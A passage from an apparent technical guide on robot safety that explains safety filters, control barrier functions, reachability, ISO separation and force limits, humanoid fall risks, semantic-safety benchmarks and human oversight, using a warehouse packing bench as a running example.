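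Tayal and Nambi also tried replacing the image scores with a simple signal for whether the robot had collided. Costs were much lower than with the full method, at 2.8 for the wheeled robot and 1.2 for the arm, but success rates dropped to 31% and 25%. They prefer the image scores because of the higher success rates. A warehouse operator with people in the aisle could reasonably prefer the version with fewer violations and have the worker pack whatever the robot doesn't.

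The safety critic can learn only from situations the robot has encountered, so it may miss a danger that was very rare in training. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that their safety claims rest on experiments rather than proof, and that they would need to recalibrate the method for a physical robot. They also run the finished policy without any check between it and the motors, so if the critic missed a dangerous swing during training, nothing in ShieldVLA would stop the arm from making it at the bench.

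## Blocking unsafe motion while the robot runs

Safety training makes a dangerous swing of the arm less likely, but it can't stop one that the policy commands anyway. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes or blocks commands that would lead to an unsafe state. It doesn't depend on how a command was produced, so the same filter can check commands from a learned policy, a hand-written program or a person steering the robot remotely.

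### The parts of a safety filter

Every filter needs a description of the safe states and a monitor that predicts whether a command will keep the robot in them. At the packing bench, the description comes from the specification's hard limits, such as the rule that no arm may cross the bench edge while anyone is in the aisle. The monitor must predict because an arm takes time to stop, and one that started braking only at the bench edge would cross it.

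The filter's remaining part is a rule for handling an unsafe command. The filter can make the smallest change to the command that keeps the robot safe, such as slowing the arm, so that the work continues. Or it can discard the command and switch to a fallback, usually braking to a stop. An engineer can also combine the two, using the fallback only when no correction is enough.

The policy's reward plays no part in this, so extra parcels can't offset a contact as they could during training.

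### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A common way to build the monitor is a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the boundary. For the gap between the gripper and a person, it can be

$$h=d-d_{\min},$$

where $d$ is the current distance and $d_{\min}$ the smallest one allowed. The filter then requires that

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

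where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a constant that the engineer chooses. The robot may use up its spare distance, but it must do so more slowly as less remains. If the condition always holds, $h$ after $t$ seconds is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. A robot that starts outside the minimum distance therefore stays outside it.

If the robot approaches at speed $u$ and the person at speed $v_{\text{person}}$, the gap shrinks at $u+v_{\text{person}}$. Substituting this into the condition gives a speed limit:

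$$u\le\alpha h-v_{\text{person}}.$$

Suppose $d_{\min}$ is 0.3 metres, $\alpha$ is 2 per second, and the policy requests 1.2 metres a second towards the aisle.

| Distance | Person's approach speed | Limit on the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0 | 1.8 m/s | The command passes unchanged |
| 0.8 m | 0 | 1.0 m/s | The robot slows to 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.6 m/s | The robot slows to 0.6 m/s |
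| 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | −0.2 m/s | The robot retreats at 0.2 m/s |

In the last row, standing still would not satisfy the condition, because the person alone is closing the gap too fast.

A real arm has several joints, and any part of it could hit someone. The filter therefore looks for the joint speeds $u$ that solve

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2$$

while meeting a barrier condition for every relevant pair of robot part and hazard. If the policy's command already meets them all, the best solution is the command itself. Otherwise the filter removes as little of the movement as it can, so an arm that may not go further forward can often still move sideways.

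A large $\alpha$ lets the robot come close before it slows down, which suits shop A's deadline, but it also requires harder braking. The simple condition guarantees safety only if the arm can carry out every correction. If the person is motionless, a robot that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at $\alpha u$. At 1 metre per second, that is 2 m/s² for $\alpha=2$ and 5 m/s² for $\alpha=5$, so an arm that can manage only 2.5 m/s² will overshoot at $\alpha=5$.

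### Looking ahead to whether the robot can still stop

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method from which Tayal and Nambi derived their safety critic, takes braking limits into account from the start. It determines whether any way of acting from the present state could keep the robot safe indefinitely. If $\ell(s)$ is the safety margin in state $s$, negative when the robot breaks a rule, the value of a state is

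$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

This is the smallest safety margin the robot will have if it acts as well as possible. If the margin is negative, harm is unavoidable even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

For an arm moving straight at a motionless person, the best action is to brake fully at once. With a maximum braking rate $a$, the arm travels another $u^2/2a$ before it stops, so

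$$V=h-\frac{u^2}{2a}.$$

With half a metre to spare and braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, the arm can stop in time from speeds of up to 1.58 metres per second. The barrier condition with $\alpha=2$ would limit it to 1.0. A reachability filter could therefore allow the policy's commanded speed of 1.2 and intervene later. It would also detect that an arm moving at 1 metre per second with only 10 centimetres to spare can no longer stop in time. For safety near people, the calculation should also assume the worst movement the person could make.

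Looking this far ahead takes a great deal of computation for a whole robot. The classical method needs exact equations of motion and a table of $V$ for every combination of positions and speeds. With 100 values for each quantity, the example above needs 10,000 entries. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so its table needs $10^{28}$ entries, and the packing robot has two arms. Engineers therefore compute the table only for small problems. For large ones they approximate it with a neural network, which loses the mathematical guarantee.

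### How far away a person has to be

Factories had rules for protecting people from robots long before robots ran learned policies. The main standard for installing industrial robots is ISO 10218-2, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It provides for separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before anyone can touch it, and force limiting, which allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. Most of these rules came from a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

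The new edition doesn't use the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the goods and the task program (ISO, 2025). If shop A started selling kitchen knives, the warehouse would have to assess the bench again, even if the robot and software stayed the same.

For separation monitoring, the robot must keep at least a protective distance from any person. With constant speeds, the formula is

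$$S_p=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+D_s+M.$$

The first term is the distance the person walks at speed $v_h$ during the system's reaction time $T_r$ and the robot's stopping time $T_s$. The robot travels $v_rT_r$ before it begins to brake and $D_s$ while braking. $M$ combines the margins for errors in measuring the person's and robot's positions and for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it.

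DGUV, the German accident insurance association, gives the standard walking speed as 1.6 metres a second. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre a second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres, and the margins total 0.2 metres. Then

$$S_p=1.6\times0.4+1.0\times0.1+0.15+0.2=1.09\text{ metres}.$$

More than half of this distance comes from the person's own walking. Slowing the robot still shortens the distance a lot, mainly because the robot then stops sooner. If the robot moves at 0.25 metres a second, with the same braking, the distance falls to about 0.51 metres.

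At the original speed, every extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, so a vision-language model that took an extra second to detect somebody would add 2.6 metres. This is another good reason to keep such models out of the part of the system that protects people.

A robot that stopped abruptly whenever someone came within 1.09 metres would be safe but jerky. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a smoother system, which uses a laser scanner to monitor an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot works at full speed when both are clear, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the outer field, and stops when they enter the inner one. If the fields at the packing bench ended at 1.09 and 2 metres, a person 1.5 metres away would slow the robot to 45% of its normal speed. The researchers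 also record where people usually stand and use this to propose new fields. At the bench, such a record might show that moving the robot half a metre back from the aisle would avoid most of the slowdowns.

### What caution costs in output

Conventional separation monitoring can stop a robot far more often than necessary because it assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed throughout the stop. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these unnecessary stops in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. Their barrier function uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how close the person and robot would come if the robot began an emergency stop now. It then subtracts a minimum distance of 25 centimetres.

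One experiment compared three controllers on a simulated industrial arm that moved objects for 15,000 seconds near a recorded person. The first controller used the conventional speed limit and could not leave its planned path. The other two used the barrier function. One of them could swerve freely, while the other could slow down and make only limited detours.

| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
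|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free detours | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier function, limited detours | 789 | 92.9% |

The gain over the conventional rule is very large, though it depends on how close the recorded person stayed to the arm. The two barrier controllers show why a filter needs testing against the user's definition of success. The controller that could detour freely completed the most laps, but it missed more than a third of its planned points and swerved into the operator's workspace. At the packing bench, a missed point might be where the gripper should release the shirt into the parcel.

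These figures measure output and accuracy, not how often each controller came too close to the person. In a test on a real arm, the barrier value sometimes went negative, meaning the arm had breached its safety limit, while the arm was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues attribute this to the arm's acceleration limits, which prevented it from reversing immediately when someone moved towards it fast. They say a larger minimum distance would help, but given these breaches, their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is too strong.

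### How hard a contact can be

Force limiting suits work in which people and robots have to touch. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a limit on force becomes a limit on speed. The calculation treats the part of the body as a spring with stiffness $k$ and a maximum tolerable force $F_{\max}$. The spring can absorb energy of $F_{\max}^2/2k$. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives

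$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \frac1\mu=\frac1{m_r}+\frac1{m_h},$$

where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre, the arm's effective mass is 6 kilograms and the person's is 3. Then $\mu$ is 2 kilograms and the arm may move at up to 0.47 metres a second. If the person's hand lies flat against the bench, it can't recoil, so $\mu$ rises to the arm's full 6 kilograms and the speed limit falls to 0.27 metres a second.

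ISO/TS 15066 made the same distinction. In the text reproduced by Certifico, contact is "transient" if the body part can recoil and "quasi-static" if it can be clamped between the robot and something else. The 2025 standard lists limits for both in an informative annex, which only offers guidance. The annex on protective distance is normative, so anyone who claims compliance must follow it.

The robot's speed has to be limited before a collision. Škerlj and Haddadin (2026) explain in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the arm's inertia determines the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of an impact, and that no controller can reduce the initial peak force. A fast controller can only help afterwards, for example by reducing the pressure on a trapped hand.

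Stopping can then be the wrong response, because an ordinary safety stop that locks the brakes may leave a person clamped, as Škerlj and Haddadin warn. Their controller can instead react in several ways, including pulling the arm back from the contact or supporting only the arm's own weight so that a person can push it away. On a real arm, it switches between these reactions in less than 0.1 milliseconds. If the packing robot trapped the worker's fingers under a parcel flap, either reaction would be better than a stop that worked exactly as designed.

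The standard applies to industrial workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, and ISO excludes settings where the public has access. It covers staff walking to the stockroom, but the warehouse couldn't rely on it if customers began using the same aisle to collect their orders.

### Adding a filter to a learned policy

Applying the industrial rules requires only the positions and speeds of people and machinery, but a learned policy also has to work among objects that no engineer measured in advance, such as jars, tools and half-folded shirts.

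One approach is to recognise nearby obstacles with cameras and apply barrier conditions to them. *VLSA* (December 2025) does this with a layer that developers can attach to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. In simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles, the paper reports a 59% improvement in the rate of avoiding the obstacles and a 17% improvement in task success. Success probably rose because hitting an obstacle often spoils the task. This is encouraging evidence that a filter doesn't have to make a robot less useful, but the tests didn't include people, who move unpredictably.

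Obstacle avoidance has to make an exception for the object the robot is picking up, since the robot must touch it. VLPSA, a related system from 2026, removes the target of a pick-and-place task from its map of obstacles.

Distance also describes many harms poorly. A jar can tip over without the gripper getting too close to anything, and an open bag can spill when the robot lifts it by the wrong side. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, apply reachability to such cases. They first train a world model on recordings that include failures. The model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state changes after a movement. A classifier then learns which latent states show a failure, such as spilled contents, and its output is the safety margin $\ell$.

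From these two models, the system can learn how safe each latent state $z$ is. Leaving out a discount factor, the rule is

$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after movement $a$. A state is only as safe as the worse of two things, the present situation and the best available future. The robot can therefore learn that a tilted bag is dangerous several movements before anything falls out. When the policy proposes a movement with a low value, the filter substitutes a safer one.

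The team tested the filter in simulation and on a real robot arm, where it filtered the actions of policies trained by imitation and of people steering remotely. The hazards included spilling the contents of a bag and knocking over cluttered objects. These experiments show that a filter can handle harms that can't be defined by a distance. However, both the prediction and the definition of failure come from learned models, so the filter has little basis for preventing a cracked jar if the recordings contain none.

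An unreliable estimate of danger is an even bigger problem in a filter than in training. Before a contact, Tayal and Nambi's image scores were only slightly better than guessing, so a filter that relied on scores like these would often block safe movements and allow dangerous ones.

### A humanoid at two electrical switches

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested a filter on a task where the robot had to touch one object and avoid the one next to it. A Unitree G1 humanoid with a rigid tool on its right wrist stood in front of two switches on a wall. A person wearing a headset steered the arm, so the experiment didn't test a learned policy, but the filter worked on the arm's commands regardless of their source.

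Before each set of trials, the robot's head camera measured the scene. The software represented the wrong switch and two areas of wall as boxes to avoid, but left out the switch the operator had chosen. Fifty times a second, the filter checked whether a command would bring the tool within 5 centimetres of a box. It let the remaining distance to that margin shrink by at most 35% per step. If the operator kept trying to cross the margin, the arm returned to its starting position and waited for permission to continue.

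The operator made 12 attempts from two standing positions. After working on the correct switch, the operator deliberately steered towards the wrong one. The operator reported that 10 attempts succeeded and that there was no contact with the wrong switch. The arm returned automatically in 11 attempts. Both failures came after the operator changed targets, apparently because the tool couldn't properly reach the new switch from where the robot stood.

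This is good evidence that the filter can run on a real humanoid and stop a deliberate error. It is weaker evidence of how often the filter would fail, because a system with no wrong contacts in 12 attempts could still have a true error rate of about one in five. The team made no unfiltered attempts on the real robot for comparison. They also kept the switches disconnected from power, so the test gives no evidence about work on live equipment.

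Liu and colleagues compared filters in simulation, where the robot pressed a button with one finger. Without a filter, it finished safely in five of nine runs. With a filter that permitted any contact with the target, it finished safely in only six, because another finger touched the guard around the button in the other three. When the filter permitted only the correct fingertip to touch the button and also controlled the direction of movement, all nine runs were safe. Which part of the robot touches which object would also matter at the packing bench, where a gripper may press on the folded shirt but its wrist should not lean on the jar beside the shirt.

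### How a filter can fail

A filter's guarantee covers only the hazards in its model. On the real G1, this model contained three boxes and did not change during the trials. The filter would not have kept the arm away from someone who stepped up beside the robot.

The robot's model of its surroundings also has to be accurate. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a robot using an old map still pressed the button safely after the panel moved 3 centimetres, but never pressed it after the panel turned 5 degrees. These errors caused no unsafe contact, but the same mismatch could easily put a real obstacle outside the box meant to contain it.

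Even with a correct model, the arm doesn't follow commands exactly. The G1's commanded position stayed at least 50 millimetres from the wrong switch, but the measured gap fell to 49.04 millimetres, probably because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands. A 50-millimetre margin is easily large enough to cover a shortfall of less than 1 millimetre. The shortfall would need to be measured separately for a heavier or faster arm.

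The hardware that runs the filter can fail too. The 2025 standard has a normative annex on how well safety functions must perform, and correct equations alone don't make a research filter on an ordinary computer meet such requirements. The program that Parma and colleagues used missed its time limit in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second, and repeated the previous command each time. One stale command lasting 2 milliseconds hardly matters, but a long run of them near a person could. The warehouse should keep a separate certified stop that still works if the filter's computer fails.

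Filters can also freeze a robot. In one of the G1 trials, the tool moved past the edge of a box into a position that the geometry program couldn't handle. The filter held the arm there, so the next check failed in the same way. The arm stayed stuck for 61 seconds, until the operator commanded it to move back. At the packing bench, a policy might repeat a blocked movement until the van had left, unless the filter reported the blocked movement to the reasoning model or alerted the worker after a few seconds.

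A filter may also block the movement needed to fix a problem. Suppose the gripper catches the worker's sleeve. To release it, the arm may need to move a few centimetres towards her, but a filter based only on distance would block this and might pull the arm and sleeve away from her. Smaller corrections may also leave the robot in positions that its demonstrations never covered, where its errors can compound. Developers should therefore test the policy with the filter on and include recoveries in the tests. They could also train it with the filter on, so that it learns what to do after a correction.

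### When stopping makes the robot fall

The usual fallback for an arm bolted to a bench is to brake and, if necessary, cut the power. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit someone standing 1.7 metres from its feet as it falls, well beyond the 1.09 metres calculated for the moving arm, so the protective distance has to cover a fall as well as the robot's reach.

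A safe stop for such a robot might mean standing still under power, stepping back or lowering itself to the floor. All of these depend on working motors, sensors and balance software, which may be what failed. Braking an arm suddenly can also disturb the robot's balance. During the G1's 61-second freeze, only the arms stopped and a separate policy kept the robot standing, so an emergency button that cut all power would have been more dangerous than the fault.

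BSI, the British standards body, says a new standard is needed because ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't apply to industry. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

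The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a committee draft, open for consultation among committee members. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint on robot governance, still described it as a committee draft in September. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication around mid-2028, after a wider vote that could change the text. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt the result as a German and European standard.

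Even when the standard is finished, much will be left to the warehouse, because Part 1 deals with the robot itself and a separate Part 2 will cover its installation in a particular workplace. The draft excludes homes and places open to the public, as well as robots whose travel a person fully controls. If the packing bench's owner replaced the fixed robot with a humanoid before the standard was published, they would need to assess the risk of a fall in every direction. Until tests showed that the robot could lower itself safely after a fault, the simplest precaution would be to keep people out of the area where it could land.

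## Judging whether an instruction is safe in its setting

A safety filter can keep the packing robot's arm away from people, but some harms don't depend on where the arm goes or how hard it presses. Suppose shop A starts selling household goods, and a customer orders a bottle of bleach and a packet of biscuits. The robot lowers the bottle gently into the parcel beside the biscuits, which would be safe if the bottle held water. Nobody is in the aisle and nothing collides, so the filter allows every movement. But if the cap leaks on the way, the customer may eat biscuits with bleach on them.

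This is a problem of semantic safety, or safety that depends on what objects and instructions mean. A robot tilts its wrist the same way to pour water or bleach, so a limit on distance or force alone would apply equally to both. An engineer could make the filter keep bleach half a metre from food, but another program would still have to recognise the bleach, and somebody would have to think of every dangerous pair of objects.

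Reasoning models are obvious candidates for judging whether an instruction is safe in its setting, because they have learned facts from text such as that bleach is poisonous. But it is hard to get them to use that knowledge when the robot is about to act.

### Why a chatbot's refusal is not enough

Chatbots decline many dangerous requests, but they usually have only the conversation to judge by. The instruction "Empty the bottle into the bucket" sounds harmless, and the danger becomes apparent only when a camera shows the label on the bottle and what is already in the bucket. Robey and colleagues argued in *Science Robotics* in 2026 that safety for robot models must take context into account.

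The setting can also change after the robot has accepted an instruction, so a single check at the start would miss dangers that arise later. Carrying a hot pan to the table may be safe when the robot sets off but dangerous ten seconds later, when a child runs into the room.

Refusing partway through a task can cause harm. A robot that stops halfway through pouring would leave an open bottle tilted over a bucket, so it has to bring the bottle upright and put it somewhere safe before it stops.

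### From a written rule to a decision

Developers usually start by putting safety rules in the system instructions, the standing text that a model receives with every request. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for robots directed by language models, includes a template for these instructions that gives the model the task, an image of the scene, a list of safety constraints and any mistakes in its previous plan. The model must return a plan, the reason for it and a description of everything in view, because it can't apply a rule about bleach to a bottle it hasn't detected. But if the model writes its answer in that order, the description comes too late to influence the plan, so a developer might do better to ask for it first.

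The next stage is to check each step before the robot carries it out. In Google's system, developers can set up the policy as a tool that the reasoning model calls, for example to place a bottle in a parcel. At each call, the model can compare the proposed step with the rules and the latest camera image. It can then respond in several ways, as these invented cases from the packing bench show.

| What the robot finds | Response |
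|---|---|
| An order contains bleach and biscuits | Use a safe alternative: pack them in separate parcels |
| An order of food includes a bottle with no label | Ask the worker what it is |
| Shop A asks for one parcel anyway, to save postage | Refuse, put the goods in the tray and continue with the next order |
| The bleach is already leaking | Set the bottle upright in the tray, stop and call the worker |

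A safe alternative is usually the best response because the customer still gets the order. How uncertain the model should be before it asks a question depends on calibration.

Checking each call before it runs doesn't protect against a danger that appears during the movement. If one call starts ten seconds of motion, the reasoning model has to keep monitoring the video and be able to cancel the call.

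A developer also has to measure how much useful work the checks prevent. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail for household robots and tests it on three sets of instructions. It measures how often the robot refuses plainly unsafe instructions. It also measures how often the robot's plans respect every constraint on the sequence of steps in long tasks where the danger depends on that sequence. The third set contains only safe instructions and is used to measure how often the robot still completes the task.

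### Noticing a danger and acting on it

Robots directed by language models often complete household tasks unsafely. *IS-Bench* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with only a general reminder to consider potential hazards. The model completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, so nearly three in five of its completed tasks involved a safety violation.

With more explicit reasoning about safety, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 62.9% of the precautions that should come before a risky step, up from 30.3%. But the researchers found a trade-off between reducing risk and completing the task. They conclude that current models are weakest at noticing dangers and can solve only the safety problems someone has pointed out to them.

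*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes AgentSafe, a set of tests with 1,350 hazardous tasks that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the models tested could perceive a hazard but failed to make a safe plan in response.

The two findings are compatible, since a model may miss one hazard and fail to act on another, but they require different remedies. If the packing robot does not detect the bleach, the developer needs a better camera view or an instruction to read every label. If it describes the bleach correctly but still packs it with the biscuits, the developer should put a separate check between the plan and the policy. Scoring only the finished parcel would not show which remedy the robot needs.

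For the warehouse, this means writing "never pack cleaning products with food" instead of "pack safely". Such rules won't cover everything, because, as Alt concluded, no specification can list every context. The model has to use its general knowledge to recognise dangers that nobody wrote down, and *IS-Bench* found it weakest there. Both sets of results come largely from models that newer ones have replaced, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a robot bought today would perform.

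### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models understand physical danger and respond to it. According to *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, the project page for the 2025 edition (ASIMOV-2.0), the researchers started with written accounts of injuries and with constraints on what a robot may do. They used generative models to turn these into realistic images and videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe, then tested whether leading models could perceive the risk, reason about it and trigger an intervention.

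Models from 2025 tended to score lower on images, videos and choices of action than on text. This is worrying for robotics because a model may give a correct written explanation of why bleach is dangerous and still fail to detect a bottle of it in a video.

The models also had trouble with the limits of the robot's body. When a question combined those limits with physics and visual evidence, every model violated the constraints at least 30% of the time. At the packing bench, such a question might give the arm's lifting limit as 3 kilograms and include a picture of a case of six full wine bottles. The model has to estimate from the picture that the case is too heavy. The developer has to supply each robot's limits, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the company hasn't tested its models on every make.

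More time to think improved the results for every model, but robots often have little time. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a model watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of electric shock and puts the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds, so the same answer at 4 seconds would be too late. Smaller models that are fast enough to run on the robot generally scored lower on ASIMOV-2.0, so a developer may have to trade some accuracy for speed. Google designed its newer reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to think about the next step while the robot carries out the current one. This hides some of the delay during routine work, but it doesn't help when a child appears suddenly.

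ASIMOV-2.0 also trains models to reason explicitly about the constraints in their system instructions, and reports the best results so far at satisfying them. Developers can read this reasoning to see whether a model considered the right rule, but AgentSafe's results suggest that a robot won't necessarily act on a sensible explanation.

ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2026, tests how well the reasoning model supervises a policy. According to Parada, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for a person when it is uncertain. Recognising an impossible task matters for safety because a robot that keeps trying to force a large jar into a small parcel may eventually break it.

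Google reports that ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models on two further safety tests, one on following safety instructions and the other on detecting people nearby. It also found that ER 2 could halt a humanoid when a person was near and resume work only once the area was clear. To do this safely, the model has to judge the scene correctly both when the person arrives and when they seem to have left. If the worker at the packing bench crouched behind the bench to pick up a dropped label, the camera might show no one even though it was still unsafe for the arm to move.

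### Safety results for Gemini Robotics 2.5

A reasoning model can approve a sensible step that the policy then carries out dangerously. *EnvTrap* found that robots often repeat a movement that worked in a safe layout even after a change to the layout has made that movement hazardous. The policy therefore needs some ability to adapt its movements to the scene.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's November 2026 model as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* reports that the model uses additional reasoning during a task to steer around hazards. In Google DeepMind's own tests, this raised safe task completion by 33% around obstacles and 43% around people.

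These are large gains, but the final rate depends on the starting rate, which NDTV doesn't give. If the robot had completed 50% of its tasks safely around people, a relative increase of 43% would bring that to about 72%, while an increase of 43 percentage points would bring it to 93%. At 72%, more than one attempt in four would still fail or be unsafe. The measure also combines safety with task completion, so a buyer would need a separate figure for how often the robot came too close to someone.

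Google also measured how well systems resist attempts to talk a robot into dangerous actions. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports the company's safety rates as 98.8% for a system using its Gemini 4 Argon model and 73.5% for ER 2.

Independent tests of robots in general are less encouraging. Știrile ProTV's *Google trains its AI robots not to injure babies* describes earlier work by Robocurve, a company that evaluates AI models in physical settings. Robots exceeded its threshold for acceptable risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the testers deliberately blurred the camera images. A model that refuses one dangerous instruction may also still follow others. Mehr News' *Google's new robot learns not to harm children* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's general models, refused to stab a baby doll but put a can on a lit stove and a utensil in a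 toaster.

Robocurve's figures come from tests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, so they don't estimate how often a robot would cause harm in ordinary work. The effect of blurred images still matters in a warehouse, where dust can build up on a camera lens. If the packing robot can no longer read labels reliably, it should stop packing goods that might be hazardous and ask the worker to clean the lens.

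### Keeping to the rules through a long shift

A rule has to hold on the last order of the day as well as the first. Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Suppose a reasoning model follows a safety rule in 99.9% of decisions and its errors are independent. Over 300 decisions, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once is

$$1-0.999^{300}\approx0.26.$$

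A model that scores well on single questions can therefore still have a high chance of breaking the rule at least once during a whole task. To bring that chance down to 3%, the model would need to follow the rule 99.99% of the time.

Memory is another difficulty. Google DeepMind gives ER 2 a context window of up to 128,000 tokens, the units into which a model divides its input. If each camera image took 250 tokens and the robot sent one a second, the images alone would fill the window in about eight and a half minutes. The software then has to discard or summarise older material. It can resend the permanent safety rules with every request, but it might lose the worker's earlier warning that the blue tray contains broken glass. Any safety information that people add during the shift should therefore go into the permanent rules.

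Ordinary code should enforce numeric rules where possible. A warehouse might, for example, limit the arm to 0.25 metres a second while it carries glass. The reasoning model must recognise the glass, but a short program can then apply the limit to every command in the same way, however many orders the robot has handled. For rules that only the model can apply, the developer should present the same unsafe requests at the start of a shift and several hours later, and compare the answers.

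### Why one layer is not enough

Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard causes an accident only if it passes through every slice. The slices are semantic, physical and operational safety. At the packing bench, these could be the reasoning model's rules, the filter on the arm, and the worker's spot checks.

The company's human-detection feature still needs the other layers of protection. The company says that a robot using an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, should stop work when someone enters its operating area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A warehouse therefore still needs a certified way to stop the arm. This remains true even though ER 2 was later found to be able to halt a humanoid, because a successful demonstration doesn't guarantee a failure rate or stopping time.

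UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds latency. This delay, like that of any slow detector, increases the distance the arm must keep from people. If the connection fails, the warehouse loses that safety layer.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the reasoning model and a camera-based filter each miss 10% of people who step into the aisle. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 1% of people. But if a dirty lens also blinds them both 2% of the time, the figure rises to about 3%, since

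$$0.02+0.98\times0.1\times0.1\approx0.03.$$

A laser scanner would reduce the risk much more than another program that used the same camera.

The comparison with cheese also makes the system seem slightly safer than it is, because some hazards meet only one or two of the slices. The filter and the scanner don't keep bleach away from biscuits. If the reasoning model misses that danger, only a spot check could catch it, and the worker opens few parcels. The warehouse could avoid relying on either by sending cleaning products to a different bench, where the robot never handles food.

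## Supervising the robot and stepping in

Many of the safeguards at the packing bench depend on a person. The reasoning model sends the worker a query about an unlabelled bottle, the robot alerts her when a linen fold fails, and she can stop the arm if it does something alarming. These safeguards work only if she notices in time, understands what has gone wrong and isn't already busy with another robot.

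### What a person can prevent, and when

A person can approve an action beforehand, stop the robot during it, take over the controls, or review the work afterwards. Stopping, correcting or taking over a working robot is called an intervention.

| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | A bad plan, such as packing bleach with biscuits | The robot has to wait, and a good plan can still lead to a bad movement |
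| Stop during the action | Harm that takes several seconds to develop, such as overfilling a bucket | Too slow for a fast swing of the arm |
| Takeover by remote control | Damage from repeated attempts, or from leaving a task half done | The operator has to understand the scene first |
| Review afterwards | A repeat of the mistake, and any harm that has not happened yet | It comes too late for a collision |

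Suppose the worker is watching the robot and needs one second to see the arm swing towards the aisle and press the stop button. At 1 metre a second, the arm travels a metre before it starts to brake and another 15 centimetres before it stops. By then it would have hit someone standing at the edge of the bench. A stop button therefore can't replace the safety filter, though it helps with slower hazards, such as a gripper that keeps pulling at a caught sleeve.

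Approval doesn't depend on fast reactions, but it takes time. If the worker spent ten seconds approving each of 60 parcels an hour, she would lose ten minutes of every hour, and she would probably soon approve them without looking. The warehouse should require approval only for unusual orders that could hurt someone. Review can also prevent harm if it comes early enough. For example, if the robot packs bleach with biscuits, the worker can catch the mistake by opening the parcel before the van leaves.

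### When people stop an approaching robot

People near a robot may also step in because it makes them uncomfortable. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) measured when this happens. They asked 41 people to sit in a chair while a humanoid 1.18 metres tall walked straight towards them at 0.4 metres a second. Each person pressed a mouse button when the robot was as close as they found comfortable. The researchers tested four arm positions in two rooms and recorded the distance once the robot had fully stopped.

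With the robot's arms down, 80% of the stopping distances were no more than 0.88 metres, compared with 1.47 metres when its arms were stretched forward. About one person in five could therefore be expected to stop a robot with its arms out before it came as close as 1.47 metres. Some of the difference arises because the distance was measured from the robot's centre to the centre of the chair, and the outstretched arms reached 45 centimetres forward. The smaller room made people less comfortable but had no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot.

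A robot that has to come close could use this result by stopping to lower its arms before continuing. In the study's planning calculation, this let the robot approach to 1.10 metres while keeping the estimated chance of an intervention below 20%.

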